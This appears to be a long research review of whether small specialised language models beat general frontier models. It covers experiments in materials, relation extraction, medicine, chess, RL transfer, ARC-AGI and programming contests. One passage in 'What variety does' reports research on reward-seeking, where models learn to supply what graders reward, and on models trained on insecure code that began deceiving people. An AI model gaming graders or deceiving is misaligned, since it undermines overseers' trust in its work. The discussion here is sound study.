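The extra training did little damage to the model's other abilities. Its average on six general tests rose from 79.0% to 79.8%, though it lost 2.3 points on one of them, a large set of exam questions from many subjects. The general text in the first step seems to have protected these abilities. Smaller models trained without such text got steadily worse at mathematics, code and Chinese, and a 10% share of it was not enough to prevent this.

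The before-and-after design is sound, but the same team built both the test and the model. Chen and colleagues used the test to find where general models were weak, and designed parts of the training to address those weaknesses. They finalised the test questions before evaluating any model and kept every question and answer out of the training data. However, the questions are based on studies dating from 1998 to 2026, and the team withheld from training only papers from 2026 onwards and a random 1% of earlier ones. The model could therefore have been trained on some of the results that the questions cover, as could the models it was compared with.

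Part of the gain may also come from better exam technique. About five-sixths of it came from the problems with several correct answers, where the score rose from 16.1% to 38.3%. The general models' usual mistake on these problems was to choose all the right options and add a wrong one. GPT-6-Astra did this on 19% of them and the other general models on 35% to 49%, but the specialised model did it on only 5%. Such restraint is good scientific practice, since the wrong options were plausible outcomes that the study had not found. But the scoring also rewards it, and the fine-tuning data included 3,400 items designed to match the formats of such tests.

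Tests by other researchers are better evidence that the model learned about materials. Its score rose by 8.6 points on one and by 14.0 points, to 72.4%, on another. But the general model DeepSeek-R1 had scored 75.2% on that second test in 2025, under somewhat different conditions.

In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues tried their third step on a much smaller model, with 0.8 billion parameters. The step added 23.5 points on problems they had generated from unseen papers in the same way as the training questions, but only 2.5 points on FrontierMat. The two tests differed in scoring and in limits on answer length, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, reporting only the first result would have made the step look much more effective.

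### Small models on a well-defined task

Relation extraction is a much narrower job. The model receives a sentence with two marked names and picks their relationship from a fixed list of labels, such as "place of birth". Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, fine-tuned five small language models, with 360 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 examples per run. They used a form of LoRA in which the number of trained parameters was only 2.4% to 3.9% of the number in the model, and training needed only one consumer graphics card.

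They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of reported relations that are correct with the share of real relations the model finds. A perfect score is 1. The table gives averages over seven tests drawn from news, encyclopaedia and web text.

| Model | Fine-tuned on the task | Worked examples in the prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 2 | 0.844 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | yes | 2 | 0.828 |
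| Llama-3.2-3B | yes | 0 | 0.821 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 0 | 0.693 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | 0 | 0.662 |

The third row compares the models with matched prompts. The best small models had two worked examples in their prompts and the frontier models had none, but a small model with no examples still beat both frontier models on all seven tests, so the examples did not cause the gap.

The researchers also fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model with 125 million parameters that can only sort text into categories, and it averaged 0.826. If such a simple model does about as well as the newer ones, the performance is due to the labelled training data, as Christou and Tsoumakas conclude.

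Training on labelled data teaches a model the conventions of a test as well as the subject. The scoring accepted only the exact label, so a frontier model that named the right relation in its own words received no credit. The widest gap was on a set of fiction passages labelled by GPT-4o, where the best small models scored about 0.75 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.32. On biographies labelled by humans, the gap was 0.92 to 0.83. The fine-tuned models could learn GPT-4o's labelling patterns from thousands of examples that the frontier models did not have.

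The frontier models also ran at their default settings, which for GPT-5.4 meant no extended reasoning. The check on prompts removed the examples from a small model's prompt but did not add any to the large models' prompts.

About 23% of the study's biographical test sentences also appeared in the training data. Removing them lowered the best small model's score from 0.917 to 0.903 and GPT-5.4's from 0.832 to 0.820, so the overlap had hardly changed the gap between them.

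Llama-3.2-3B, trained on general and literary text together, scored 0.827 on the general tests and 0.825 on the literary ones. Separate versions for each field scored only slightly higher, at 0.844 and 0.828. Continued pre-training on novels before fine-tuning changed the literary scores by 0.002 at most.

The small models could also be brittle. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained without worked examples averaged only 0.277 on the general tests, because it kept answering with labels from other tests. The same model reached 0.824 when it had examples in both training and testing. Christou and Tsoumakas trained each version only once, so they cannot say how often such failures would recur.

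### When domain training adds little

*Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* also measures how close a fine-tuned general model comes to ConfliBERT, a specialist model for conflict. Shreyas Meher of Erasmus University Rotterdam fine-tuned the general model ModernBERT to sort terrorist attacks into nine types, using 170,623 descriptions of attacks from before 2017. The fine-tuning took about four hours on one processor. Meher then tested the model on 37,709 attacks from 2017 onwards.

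ModernBERT's accuracy was 75.46% and ConfliBERT's was 79.34%. On common attack types their F1 scores were nearly equal, at 0.95 and 0.96 for bombings and 0.92 and 0.91 for kidnappings. On hijackings, which made up 0.4% of the test, ModernBERT scored 0.37 and ConfliBERT 0.70. Meher's explanation is that specialised pre-training helps most where labelled examples are scarce. There were only 613 hijackings to train on, and ConfliBERT's pre-training had already covered the vocabulary.

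Assassinations are a partial exception to this pattern. They made up 7.4% of the test, and ModernBERT trailed on them too, scoring 0.66 against the specialist's 0.79. That difference would matter to someone who studies political killings. Meher concludes more broadly that domain pre-training is worth less as general models improve, based on both this result and the growth of general training data. The comparison shows that an overall gap of four points remained in 2026, but a single comparison can't show how fast the gap was closing.

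Meher also gave 2,000 of the attacks to commercial models, with instructions but no examples. The best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, got 65.85% right, but it is a light, fast model, so its score is weak evidence about the most capable models. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on conflict data, reached 72.85% on the same sample. ConfliBERT, though far smaller at 110 million parameters, reached 79.70%.

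Specialisation can also make a model worse at its own subject. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared the general Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text. At choosing the right definition of a medical term from five options, the general model scored 76.1% and the medical one 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. At deciding whether a word in a health record was jargon, the general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, where guessing would have given 50%.

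On the second task, there were 368 cases that only UltraMedical got wrong, and in 367 of them it had labelled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. It was also overconfident, in that it was right less often than its probabilities implied. Keng and Sun traced part of the problem to a few network components that made the answer "jargon" more likely and to which the fine-tuned model gave more weight. When they reduced the influence of these components, the model's score rose to 56.1%.

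The experiment compared one pair of models, and the researchers had no control over how UltraMedical was made. They tried to fine-tune their own version for a cleaner comparison, but did not get one reliable enough to use. They also chose unusual tasks, so the result doesn't show that UltraMedical is worse at medicine in general, but it does show that a model labelled "medical" won't necessarily perform better on medical language.

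### Chess

Chess is the usual example of a specialist's advantage. Rosenblat uses it to argue for small models in an article that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished in August 2026. The article mentions that Rosenblat trained a 15-million-parameter language model from scratch on a home desktop computer, using only chess. The model predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time.

This is close to worthless as evidence about specialised models, and Rosenblat reports it only in a footnote. There is no score for a general model on the same positions, or for a simple rule such as always choosing the most common move. Predicting what a person will play is also a different skill from playing well.

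Princeton University researchers ran a more informative chess experiment two months later, releasing a language model called Queen. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen has 4 billion parameters and an Elo rating of 2697, which is grandmaster strength. It contains a network from the open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero. The network reads the board and passes its output to an ordinary small language model, which writes out a move and the reasons for it.

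The researchers rated the parts separately. The chess network alone reached an Elo rating of 2987, which was 290 points above the combined system. With a lead of that size, the stronger player should take about 84% of the points in a match. Without the chess network, the language model was rated 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Nearly all the chess ability therefore came from the specialised part, and joining it to a language model made the play somewhat weaker but added explanations in words. Among these experiments, this one shows the clearest advantage for a specialist.

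### Two designs that cannot answer the question

*Cross-Task Benchmarking and Evaluation of General-Purpose and Code-Specific Large Language Models* (Das, Bhattacharya and Gupta, 2025) reports that models for programming beat general models even on tests unrelated to programming. CodeLlama-34B led the best general model by 4.8 to 11.7 points on five tests of knowledge, common sense and school mathematics. The researchers credit its training on code, which they think teaches a model to reason in a more structured way.

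CodeLlama-34B has 34 billion parameters, while the general models it beat on those tests, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, have about 7 and 8 billion. A model four or five times as large would probably have won whatever its training, and Das and colleagues note that size contributes significantly to performance. Training on code may well help with other tasks, but this comparison can't show that it does. Comparing Llama-2-13B with CodeLlama-13B, both of which were in their collection, would have come close to a before-and-after test, because the two models are the same size and CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code.

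The other weak design does not compare the specialised model with any other model. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) trained a model called Mini-Enedina from scratch, solely for analysing the bending and fatigue of rotating shafts. It has 37.5 million parameters, and they trained it on 60,000 computer-generated problems with solutions.

Mini-Enedina's perplexity was 1.08 on 6,000 further problems from the same program. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and 1 means complete certainty. The researchers take this as a sign of reliability that large general models have not shown in engineering calculations, and attribute it to the model's narrow focus.

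Leitão Filho and colleagues acknowledge that no engineer judged the answers and that they did not fine-tune a general model on the same 60,000 problems. They therefore cannot tell whether the narrow design helped or whether any model would have learned the same thing from the data. Much of the text that the model had to predict was fixed formatting and standard lines of code, which lowers perplexity even if the model knows nothing about shafts.

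Another, simpler objection is that the correct answers came from a program that already solves these problems, so the specialised model's natural competitor would be a general model that could call that program.

### The general models underneath

The better experiments show that a small specialised model can match or beat a frontier model on a narrow task, though under fairly specific conditions. The task had a fixed set of answers, and the researchers had more than 100,000 training examples.

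The experiments also fine-tuned only the small models on the task data. GPT-6-Astra, GPT-5.4 and the commercial models in the terrorism test worked from a prompt. The results therefore measure what training on a task is worth compared with describing it, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't show how small models compare with large ones. Outsiders would find it hard to fine-tune both on the same data because, as Rosenblat notes, many makers of proprietary models have stopped offering fine-tuning.

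Most of the winning models also started from a general base, the exceptions being ConfliBERT and the chess network. The materials model began as Qwen, the relation extractors as Llama, Qwen and SmolLM, and even RoBERTa had been trained on broad text before it was specialised. The materials model's extra pre-training used 10.94 billion tokens, around a thousandth or less of the tens of trillions that, on Schulman's figures, go into a leading base model.

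The choice of base model matters more on harder tasks. In relation extraction, Qwen2.5's 3-billion-parameter version did no better on the general tests than its 0.5-billion-parameter version after the same fine-tuning. On the harder materials problems, the best specialised version of the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 20.5%, while the 35-billion-parameter model scored 36.7% before the researchers trained it on materials. The smaller model did, however, receive less extra pre-training than the larger one later received.

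## Whether training on one kind of task improves others

Continued training on materials science left the Qwen model's other abilities roughly unchanged. Developers of frontier models train them in mathematics, programming and the use of a web browser, but the case for one general model depends a good deal on whether this training also improves work it didn't cover. If it does, each new skill makes the general model harder for specialised models to match. Otherwise, a frontier model is a large collection of skills that its developer paid for separately, and a specialist company can pay for only the one it needs.

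### Ng and Sutskever

Andrew Ng leans towards the second reading. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he explains that the first wave of models became broad because the public web covers so many subjects. Once developers had used almost all of it, they had to work on one subject at a time. To teach a model a particular programming language or a niche of healthcare or finance, researchers now find or generate a large amount of text about it, remove poor material and duplicates, and paraphrase the rest. To teach it to use a browser, they build simulated websites where it can practise a narrow set of tasks repeatedly. A person can do a wider range of tasks after far less reading and practice. Ng still expects this piecemeal work, helped by the limited generalisation that models do show, to keep progress rapid.

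In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. He was puzzled that models did well on hard tests but still made elementary mistakes. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one, then bring back the first when told about the second.

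Sutskever offered two explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or companies' teams may base training tasks on the tests on which they want a new model to look good, so that scores improve more than ability. He thinks today's models resemble a student who does well at competitive programming after practising for 10,000 hours and memorising every technique. Most people would expect a student who does well after only 100 hours to have the better career.

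He gave no measurements, and based his description of the companies' training teams on what he had heard. He also has a stake in the matter, because his company has raised $3 billion to pursue a different technical approach. But others can test his second explanation. If it is right, a model should do much better on the kinds of task its developers trained it for than on others of similar difficulty.

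Sutskever expects specialisation even if machines come to learn as well as people do. He said that "competition loves specialization", in markets as in evolution. One company would use a great deal of computation and experience to become excellent at litigation, for example, and its rivals would choose other fields rather than repeat that work. Patel objected that copies of a single good learner could work in every job at once and then pool what they had learned, which people cannot do. He argued that companies would specialise only if several of them got such a learner at about the same time. Sutskever thinks this is the most likely course. His forecast therefore depends more on how close together companies reach that point than on how well models generalise. It is about which company leads in each field, since every company would own a general learner.

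### How developers build and buy practice

The practice Ng describes takes place in what developers call a reinforcement learning environment, which consists of a task, a place where the model can attempt it, and a program that grades the result. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, built several such environments for a model with 7 billion parameters. For programming, they collected 12,000 problems with test cases. The model writes a program, which runs in a sealed-off part of the computer for at most 30 seconds. The model earns 1 point if the program passes the tests and 0 otherwise.

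The model attempts each problem several times. The training algorithm takes each attempt's score, subtracts the group's average, and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they have the same score and the model learns nothing from the problem.

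Someone has to adjust each environment to the model. Li and colleagues had 2,400 grid puzzles that were too hard for their model at first, so they gave partial credit for each cell filled in correctly. The puzzles also came without solutions, so the researchers used another model's answers as the key. Adjusting a simulated office or online shop presumably takes far more work.

Developers build reinforcement learning environments in-house and buy them from suppliers. In January 2026, Kourabi and Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis argued in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that major gains in capability were coming from more computation for reinforcement learning. Sutskever had also heard that companies were by then using more computation for it than for pre-training.

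Companies would have reason to buy many training environments whether or not general models still generalise, so their spending on environments fits both views equally well. Each environment is good value if practice in it improves many kinds of work, and a company needs a separate set for every job if practice improves only the task at hand. The two views differ over how well a model does a job before anyone has built an environment for it, and researchers can check that by training a model on one subject and testing it on another.

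### Training on one subject and testing on another

Li and colleagues trained two versions of the same Qwen model, the base model and an instruct model that had already been trained further to follow instructions. They trained each version on one subject at a time, then tested it on mathematics, programming and puzzles. The table shows the effects of training on DeepScaleR, a broad collection of mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a number game in which the player has to reach a target using each given number exactly once. The puzzles include Knights and Knaves, in which the solver works out who is lying, and Zebra, a set of grid puzzles.

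| Model and training | Countdown | Programming (average of two tests) | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 1.1% | 67.5% | 17.9% | 0.3% |
| Base, after DeepScaleR | 0.0% | 60.6% | 26.7% | 21.5% |
| Base, after Countdown | 76.6% | 29.6% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Instruct, before training | 24.4% | 72.9% | 10.1% | 31.5% |
| Instruct, after DeepScaleR | 35.3% | 65.8% | 25.0% | 29.7% |
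| Instruct, after Countdown | 66.9% | 70.5% | 24.3% | 29.4% |

After training on Countdown, the base model became very good at Countdown but lost more than half of its programming score. Training on DeepScaleR raised the base model's score on one programming test from 70.1% to 82.0% and lowered its score on another from 64.8% to 39.2%. Since two tests of the same skill moved so far in opposite directions, the training probably changed something other than that skill.

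The base model probably improved on Zebra, a test of grid logic, because it learned to present its answers in a form that the grading program could read. It scored almost nothing before training, about 21% after either kind of mathematical practice, and 31.2% after programming practice. Mathematics and programming are unlikely to have both taught it grid logic. The instruct model, which could already present readable answers, started at 31.5% and never gained as much as a point on Zebra from mathematics or programming. Li and colleagues also found the opposite effect in mathematics, where the base model, after programming practice, gave some answers in formats from which the grading program could not extract a result.

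Some of the transfer looks genuine. Training on mathematics more than doubled the instruct model's score on Knights and Knaves. Training on Knights and Knaves raised the base model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 56.4% to 68.4%. It also doubled the base model's score on a harder contest, though only from three right answers to six out of 30. But training the instruct model on grid puzzles cut its score on Countdown from 24.4% to 2.5%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the puzzles' rigid format.

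Later experiments found similarly uneven results. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that practice on mathematics helped modestly with other mathematics tests but did almost nothing for programming or science at any model size. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at Zebra puzzles as training went on. In translation, larger networks had less interference between tasks, but size evidently does not prevent every kind of negative transfer.

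The widest gap appears in *When Domains Interact* (2026), which compared training on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. A model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on the logic test, while models trained on the other subjects mostly levelled off at around 30%. Transfer was much stronger for mathematics and science. The researchers suspect that logic and puzzles were too rare in the pre-training text for training on other subjects to bring out those skills.

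*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning on one subject improves performance on others, using Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training on one subject helped with others that pre-training had covered well, such as mathematics, programming and science, but mainly on the easier tests. It made little or no difference on harder ones, including a recent programming benchmark and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities the base model already has.

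If training on a narrow task mostly brings out abilities the base model already has, then most of the generalising happens in pre-training. A specialist company that starts from a good open base model gets that breadth for free, and its training needs to bring out only the abilities its own tasks require. A frontier developer has the same base but has to bring out the full range of abilities.

### Why the same practice helps one task and harms another

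In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative of these experiments and tried to explain the pattern. They trained two models, Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (12 billion), on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run had 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts in total.

Gemma and Qwen both improved at mathematics after training on identical data, but on many other tests one improved while the other got worse. Besides coming from different makers, the models differed in their earlier training. Gemma had already had instruction training, while this Qwen was a base model, a difference that also mattered a great deal in Li and colleagues' work. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but not everything else.

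Cheng and colleagues had Qwen answer each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after it. They used a language model to sort the answers by strategy, such as exhaustive search or an algebraic shortcut. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the untrained model used three strategies, while the trained one used binary search all 16 times.

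Their theory separates the choice of a strategy from its execution. Training on mathematics raises the probability of the strategies that work in mathematics, and the preference carries over to any problem that looks similar to the model. Let *S* be the strategies that the training favours on a new problem, and *M* the strategies that would solve it. In the limiting case where training has run its course and the model executes every strategy perfectly, the chance of success goes from *p*(*M*) to

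*p*(*S* and *M*) / *p*(*S*),

where *p* is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy from the set. Suppose the base model chooses strategy A 20% of the time, B 30% and C 50%, and mathematics rewards A and B. After training it chooses A 40% of the time, B 60%, and C never. On a new task that only A can solve, its success rate doubles from 20% to 40%. On one that only C can solve, it drops from 50% to zero. The same training has produced both transfer and forgetting, and nobody could tell which to expect without knowing what the new task requires.

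Real models change less completely than that, and the theory assumes a fixed set of strategies. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 earlier answers to the same question. This could reflect new abilities, but 16 answers are a small sample. A strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of appearing in none of them.

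The theory also explains a finding that had seemed contradictory. Training often makes a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Qwen showed this pattern on a 2024 mathematics contest because training had strengthened its usual strategies at the expense of rare ones that some hard problems need. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model almost always failed, training strengthened the rare strategies instead. Success on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%, though the model had been trained only on mathematics.

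There is also evidence for broad transfer. Cheng and colleagues cite work by Huan and colleagues (2025), which found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance in other fields, and did so more widely than fine-tuning on worked solutions. Cheng and colleagues confirmed in most cases that reinforcement learning transferred better. After fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics and Qwen at much of it, though on one difficult science test the fine-tuned Qwen beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning. Their explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the solutions, while reinforcement learning strengthens any strategy that works.

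The effects of training are also easier to predict for some kinds of task than for others. Cheng and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 200 steps of training and used it to predict scores up to step 350, which took nearly twice the computation. The predictions held well for mathematics but were unreliable for programming and planning, even though one of the two runs included some programming problems. On this evidence, a company can estimate how more training in mathematics will affect a model's mathematics, but has much less idea how it will affect other work.

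### What variety does

All these experiments trained models on one or two subjects at a time, whereas frontier developers mix many, and that difference could be decisive. On 3 December 2026, Apollo Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It describes mathematically why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning, and predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation will favour strategies that work across many environments.

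A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a model can succeed in an environment by a trick that works only there or by a strategy that works everywhere. The trick starts out 64 times as likely, and each round of training doubles the weight of whatever succeeds. After 12 rounds in a single environment, both weights have doubled 12 times, so the trick is still 64 times as likely. If the 12 rounds are split evenly between two environments, each trick's weight doubles only six times, because the trick fails in the other environment. The general strategy's weight still doubles 12 times, which makes it as likely as each trick. With three environments, it ends up four times as likely, although the total computation is the same and generality is not itself rewarded.

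The calculation assumes that a gain in one environment carries over in full to the others, but the experiments that train a model on one subject show that it often does not. When only part of the gain carries over, a model needs more varied training to get the same effect. However, these small experiments probably understate how much a frontier model generalises, because it practises thousands of different things while a model in an experiment may practise only Countdown.

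Training on many kinds of task may also spread a behaviour that nobody wants. The strategy that works in the most environments may be to work out what the grader rewards and supply that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier analysis, examined this case with a toy model in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate by the end, provided the training is varied enough. The rarer it is at first, the more variety this takes, and the boundary between dominating and not dominating is close to a straight line when initial frequency and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales. Reward-seeking would raise scores wherever there is a grader but might not improve the work where there is none, which is close to the gap between tests and practical use that troubled Sutskever.

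There is also evidence that behaviour spreads more readily than skill. Researchers found that models trained on a narrow form of misconduct, such as writing insecure code, began to deceive people and give harmful advice in unrelated conversations. OpenAI similarly reports that reinforcing a set of beneficial traits improved models' conduct more broadly. Both results show that reinforcement learning can change a model well beyond the tasks it trains on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each training environment teaches one isolated skill. Neither shows that practice in one subject makes a model more capable in another.

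### ARC-AGI-3

The best public test of unfamiliar tasks is probably ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small interactive games that ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, launched in March 2026. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the aim by trying things out. At launch, people could solve every game, while frontier models scored under 1%. Those models were already strong at mathematics and programming, in which their developers had invested heavily, but almost none of that ability carried over to the games. This is the result one would expect from Ng's and Sutskever's views.

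Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, a result ARC Prize verified. So general models could learn to do this, despite the March scores.

Targeted preparation could explain part of the rise. The adapted test setup alone adds almost 30 points to Astra's score. A test setup is the software that connects the model to the game, and it can affect what the model sees and how much it retains of its earlier play. Changing the setup does not change the model's parameters, so those points come from engineering for a particular job, which is the lightest form of specialisation.

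The larger rise, from under 1% to more than 70% on the standard setup, is harder to attribute. ARC Prize published some of the games, so developers could have built thousands of similar ones and trained on them. Success on new games after such practice would still be generalisation, since a model can't memorise a game it has not met, but only to similar tasks. It would resemble the logic result in *When Domains Interact*, where practice on logic took a model to 97% on logic and practice on anything else did not. Alternatively, the models may have improved at exploring and planning through many other kinds of training, which would fit the argument from variety. The developers have not published enough about their training for outsiders to tell these explanations apart.

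Scores on ARC Prize's previous test, ARC-AGI-2, followed a similar course. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra has now scored 95.8%. Each time, scores rose quickly after developers had a chance to study the format, then fell to almost nothing when a new format appeared. Scores from the day a new kind of test appears are therefore more useful for judging transfer than scores from half a year later.

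## Specialised systems against newer general models in finance, medicine, mathematics and programming

A specialised system usually stops improving when its training ends, but its builders have to keep ahead of general models that can improve as fast as they did on ARC-AGI-3. Finance, medicine, mathematics and programming have all had specialised systems that led their field when they appeared, and researchers have since compared most of them with newer general models.

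### Two specialists from 2023

In March 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg published BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. Its training data combined about 363 billion tokens of financial documents, many from Bloomberg's own archive, with 345 billion tokens of general text. On financial tests it beat the open general models of its day, including one with more than three times as many parameters.

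GPT-4 came out the same month. In *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023), researchers from Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan ran it on five of the same public tests, with as many worked examples as Bloomberg had used, and compared the results with Bloomberg's published scores.

| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of sentences in financial news | 51 | 86 |
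| Judging the tone of financial posts and headlines | 75 | 88 |
| Classifying headlines about the gold price | 82 | 86 |
| Answering linked questions about company reports | 43 | 76 |
| Finding names in loan agreements | 61 | 57 |

One of the best private archives in finance did not make up for GPT-4's greater general ability. The financial data may still have helped, since GPT-4 was probably much larger, though OpenAI never published its size. The exception is finding names, where an old-fashioned statistical program trained on similar loan agreements scored 83 and beat both language models, much as small models trained on labelled examples beat frontier models at relation extraction.

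Google's Med-PaLM 2, also from 2023, was a general model, PaLM 2, fine-tuned on medical questions. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a collection of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Nori and colleagues at Microsoft answered it that November in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, which left GPT-4's parameters alone and changed only the prompt. Asked plainly, GPT-4 scored 81.7%. The researchers then added four techniques, one after another:

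1. With five worked examples chosen at random, the score rose to 83.9%.
2. With step-by-step explanations, which GPT-4 wrote for the examples and then for its own answers, it rose to 87.3%.
3. With examples chosen for their similarity to the question, it rose to 88.4%.
4. With several attempts at each question, the options in a different order each time and a majority vote, it rose to 90.2%.

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and had an interest in this result. The third technique also searches a bank of solved exam questions, so the general model could draw on specialised material, though it had not been trained on it. In 2024 Nori and colleagues reported that o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 96% on MedQA without the elaborate prompting. That was 14 points higher than the earlier general model had scored with plain prompting, when it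 trailed the specialist by about five points.

Hospitals that cannot send patient data to an outside company may need smaller models. In *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared nine general and eight medical models that a Canadian hospital could run on its own hardware, and concluded that the general ones did better. Much of the comparison is uneven, since the medical group included a program for recognising Chinese medical terms, and one general model, Gemma-2-9B, scored barely above chance. The most informative pair is Llama-3-8B and a medical version of it. The general model scored higher on one set of medical exam questions (57.5% to 53.7%), on MedQA (59.7% to 57.2%) and on questions about research abstracts (74.8% to 74.0%). These gaps are small, but they all favour the general model, as they did when Keng and Sun compared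 another medical Llama with its general counterpart.

### Clinical and legal tools that search documents

Companies that sell AI to doctors and lawyers now mostly offer a model combined with a search of professional literature. OpenEvidence, an American service for doctors, answers questions with citations to medical journals. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), a study led from NYU Langone Health, compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which draws on a widely used clinical reference work, with the general models GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 1,000 test items came from MedQA and from HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors.

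The general models did better than both tools, even though the tools could search the literature. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because OpenAI made HealthBench, but that would not explain why competitors' models also did better than the tools. A more serious objection is that exam questions test settled knowledge, which a large model has already absorbed, possibly along with the answers. MedQA doesn't measure how well a system can find a doctor the latest trial of a drug and provide a reference to check.

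*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study led from Stanford University, tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two big legal publishers. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 had no access to legal documents, so the tools' ability to search them could alone account for the gap.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, removed most of that difference in October 2025 by letting ChatGPT search the web. It compared ChatGPT with three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and with lawyers working without AI. All four AI systems scored between 74% and 78% overall, against 69% for the lawyers. The legal products were still better at citing authoritative sources, which matters a great deal for court filings. The test did not include LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters, whose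 private collections are the hardest for a general model to reach.

### Programming contests

OpenAI has published a direct comparison between a specialised system and its general successor at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming competition for school pupils. The IOI has six problems worth 100 points each. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem and earn partial credit for solving subtasks.

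For the 2024 contest, OpenAI continued the reinforcement learning of its general reasoning model o1 on hard programming problems, and called the result o1-ioi. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy that its engineers built around the model:

1. They split each problem into its subtasks and had the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. The model also wrote test inputs, and the engineers' software put programs that gave identical outputs into one group.
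3. The software ranked the groups with a learned scoring function and with penalties for failed tests, which the engineers had tuned on earlier contests.
4. It submitted the top programs, starting with the hardest subtask.

The system scored 213 points under contest conditions, which put it near the middle of the field. Choosing 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so its selection strategy added nearly 60 points.

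OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, its next general reasoning model, which scored 395.64, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. The researchers generated 1,024 answers per problem and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation, without dividing the problems into subtasks or using a tuned ranking. During training, o3 had learned a version of the engineers' trick by itself, writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one.

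On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training given to o1-ioi raised this to 1807, and the full hand-built strategy raised it to 2214. o3 reached 2724 without that strategy. Specialisation therefore added 541 points to o1's rating, while the newer general model scored 1,051 points above o1. The comparison is limited because OpenAI gave o3 much more training than o1-ioi and did not report how much the strategy would have added to o3's rating, which may have been a good deal.

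OpenAI dropped contest-specific models the following year. The Decoder reports that the company entered the 2025 IOI with a group of general reasoning models and finished behind only five of 330 human contestants. In September 2025 general models also solved all 12 problems of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a university competition in which the best human team solved 11. In a blog post, the programmer Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the company had not trained any model for the contest.

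A specialised system then took the lead again. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the chip company NVIDIA prepared a system for the 2026 IOI. It scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best human contestant. NVIDIA ran it during the contest under the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants, but unofficially and without supervision by the organisers. It used up to 760 NVIDIA processors.

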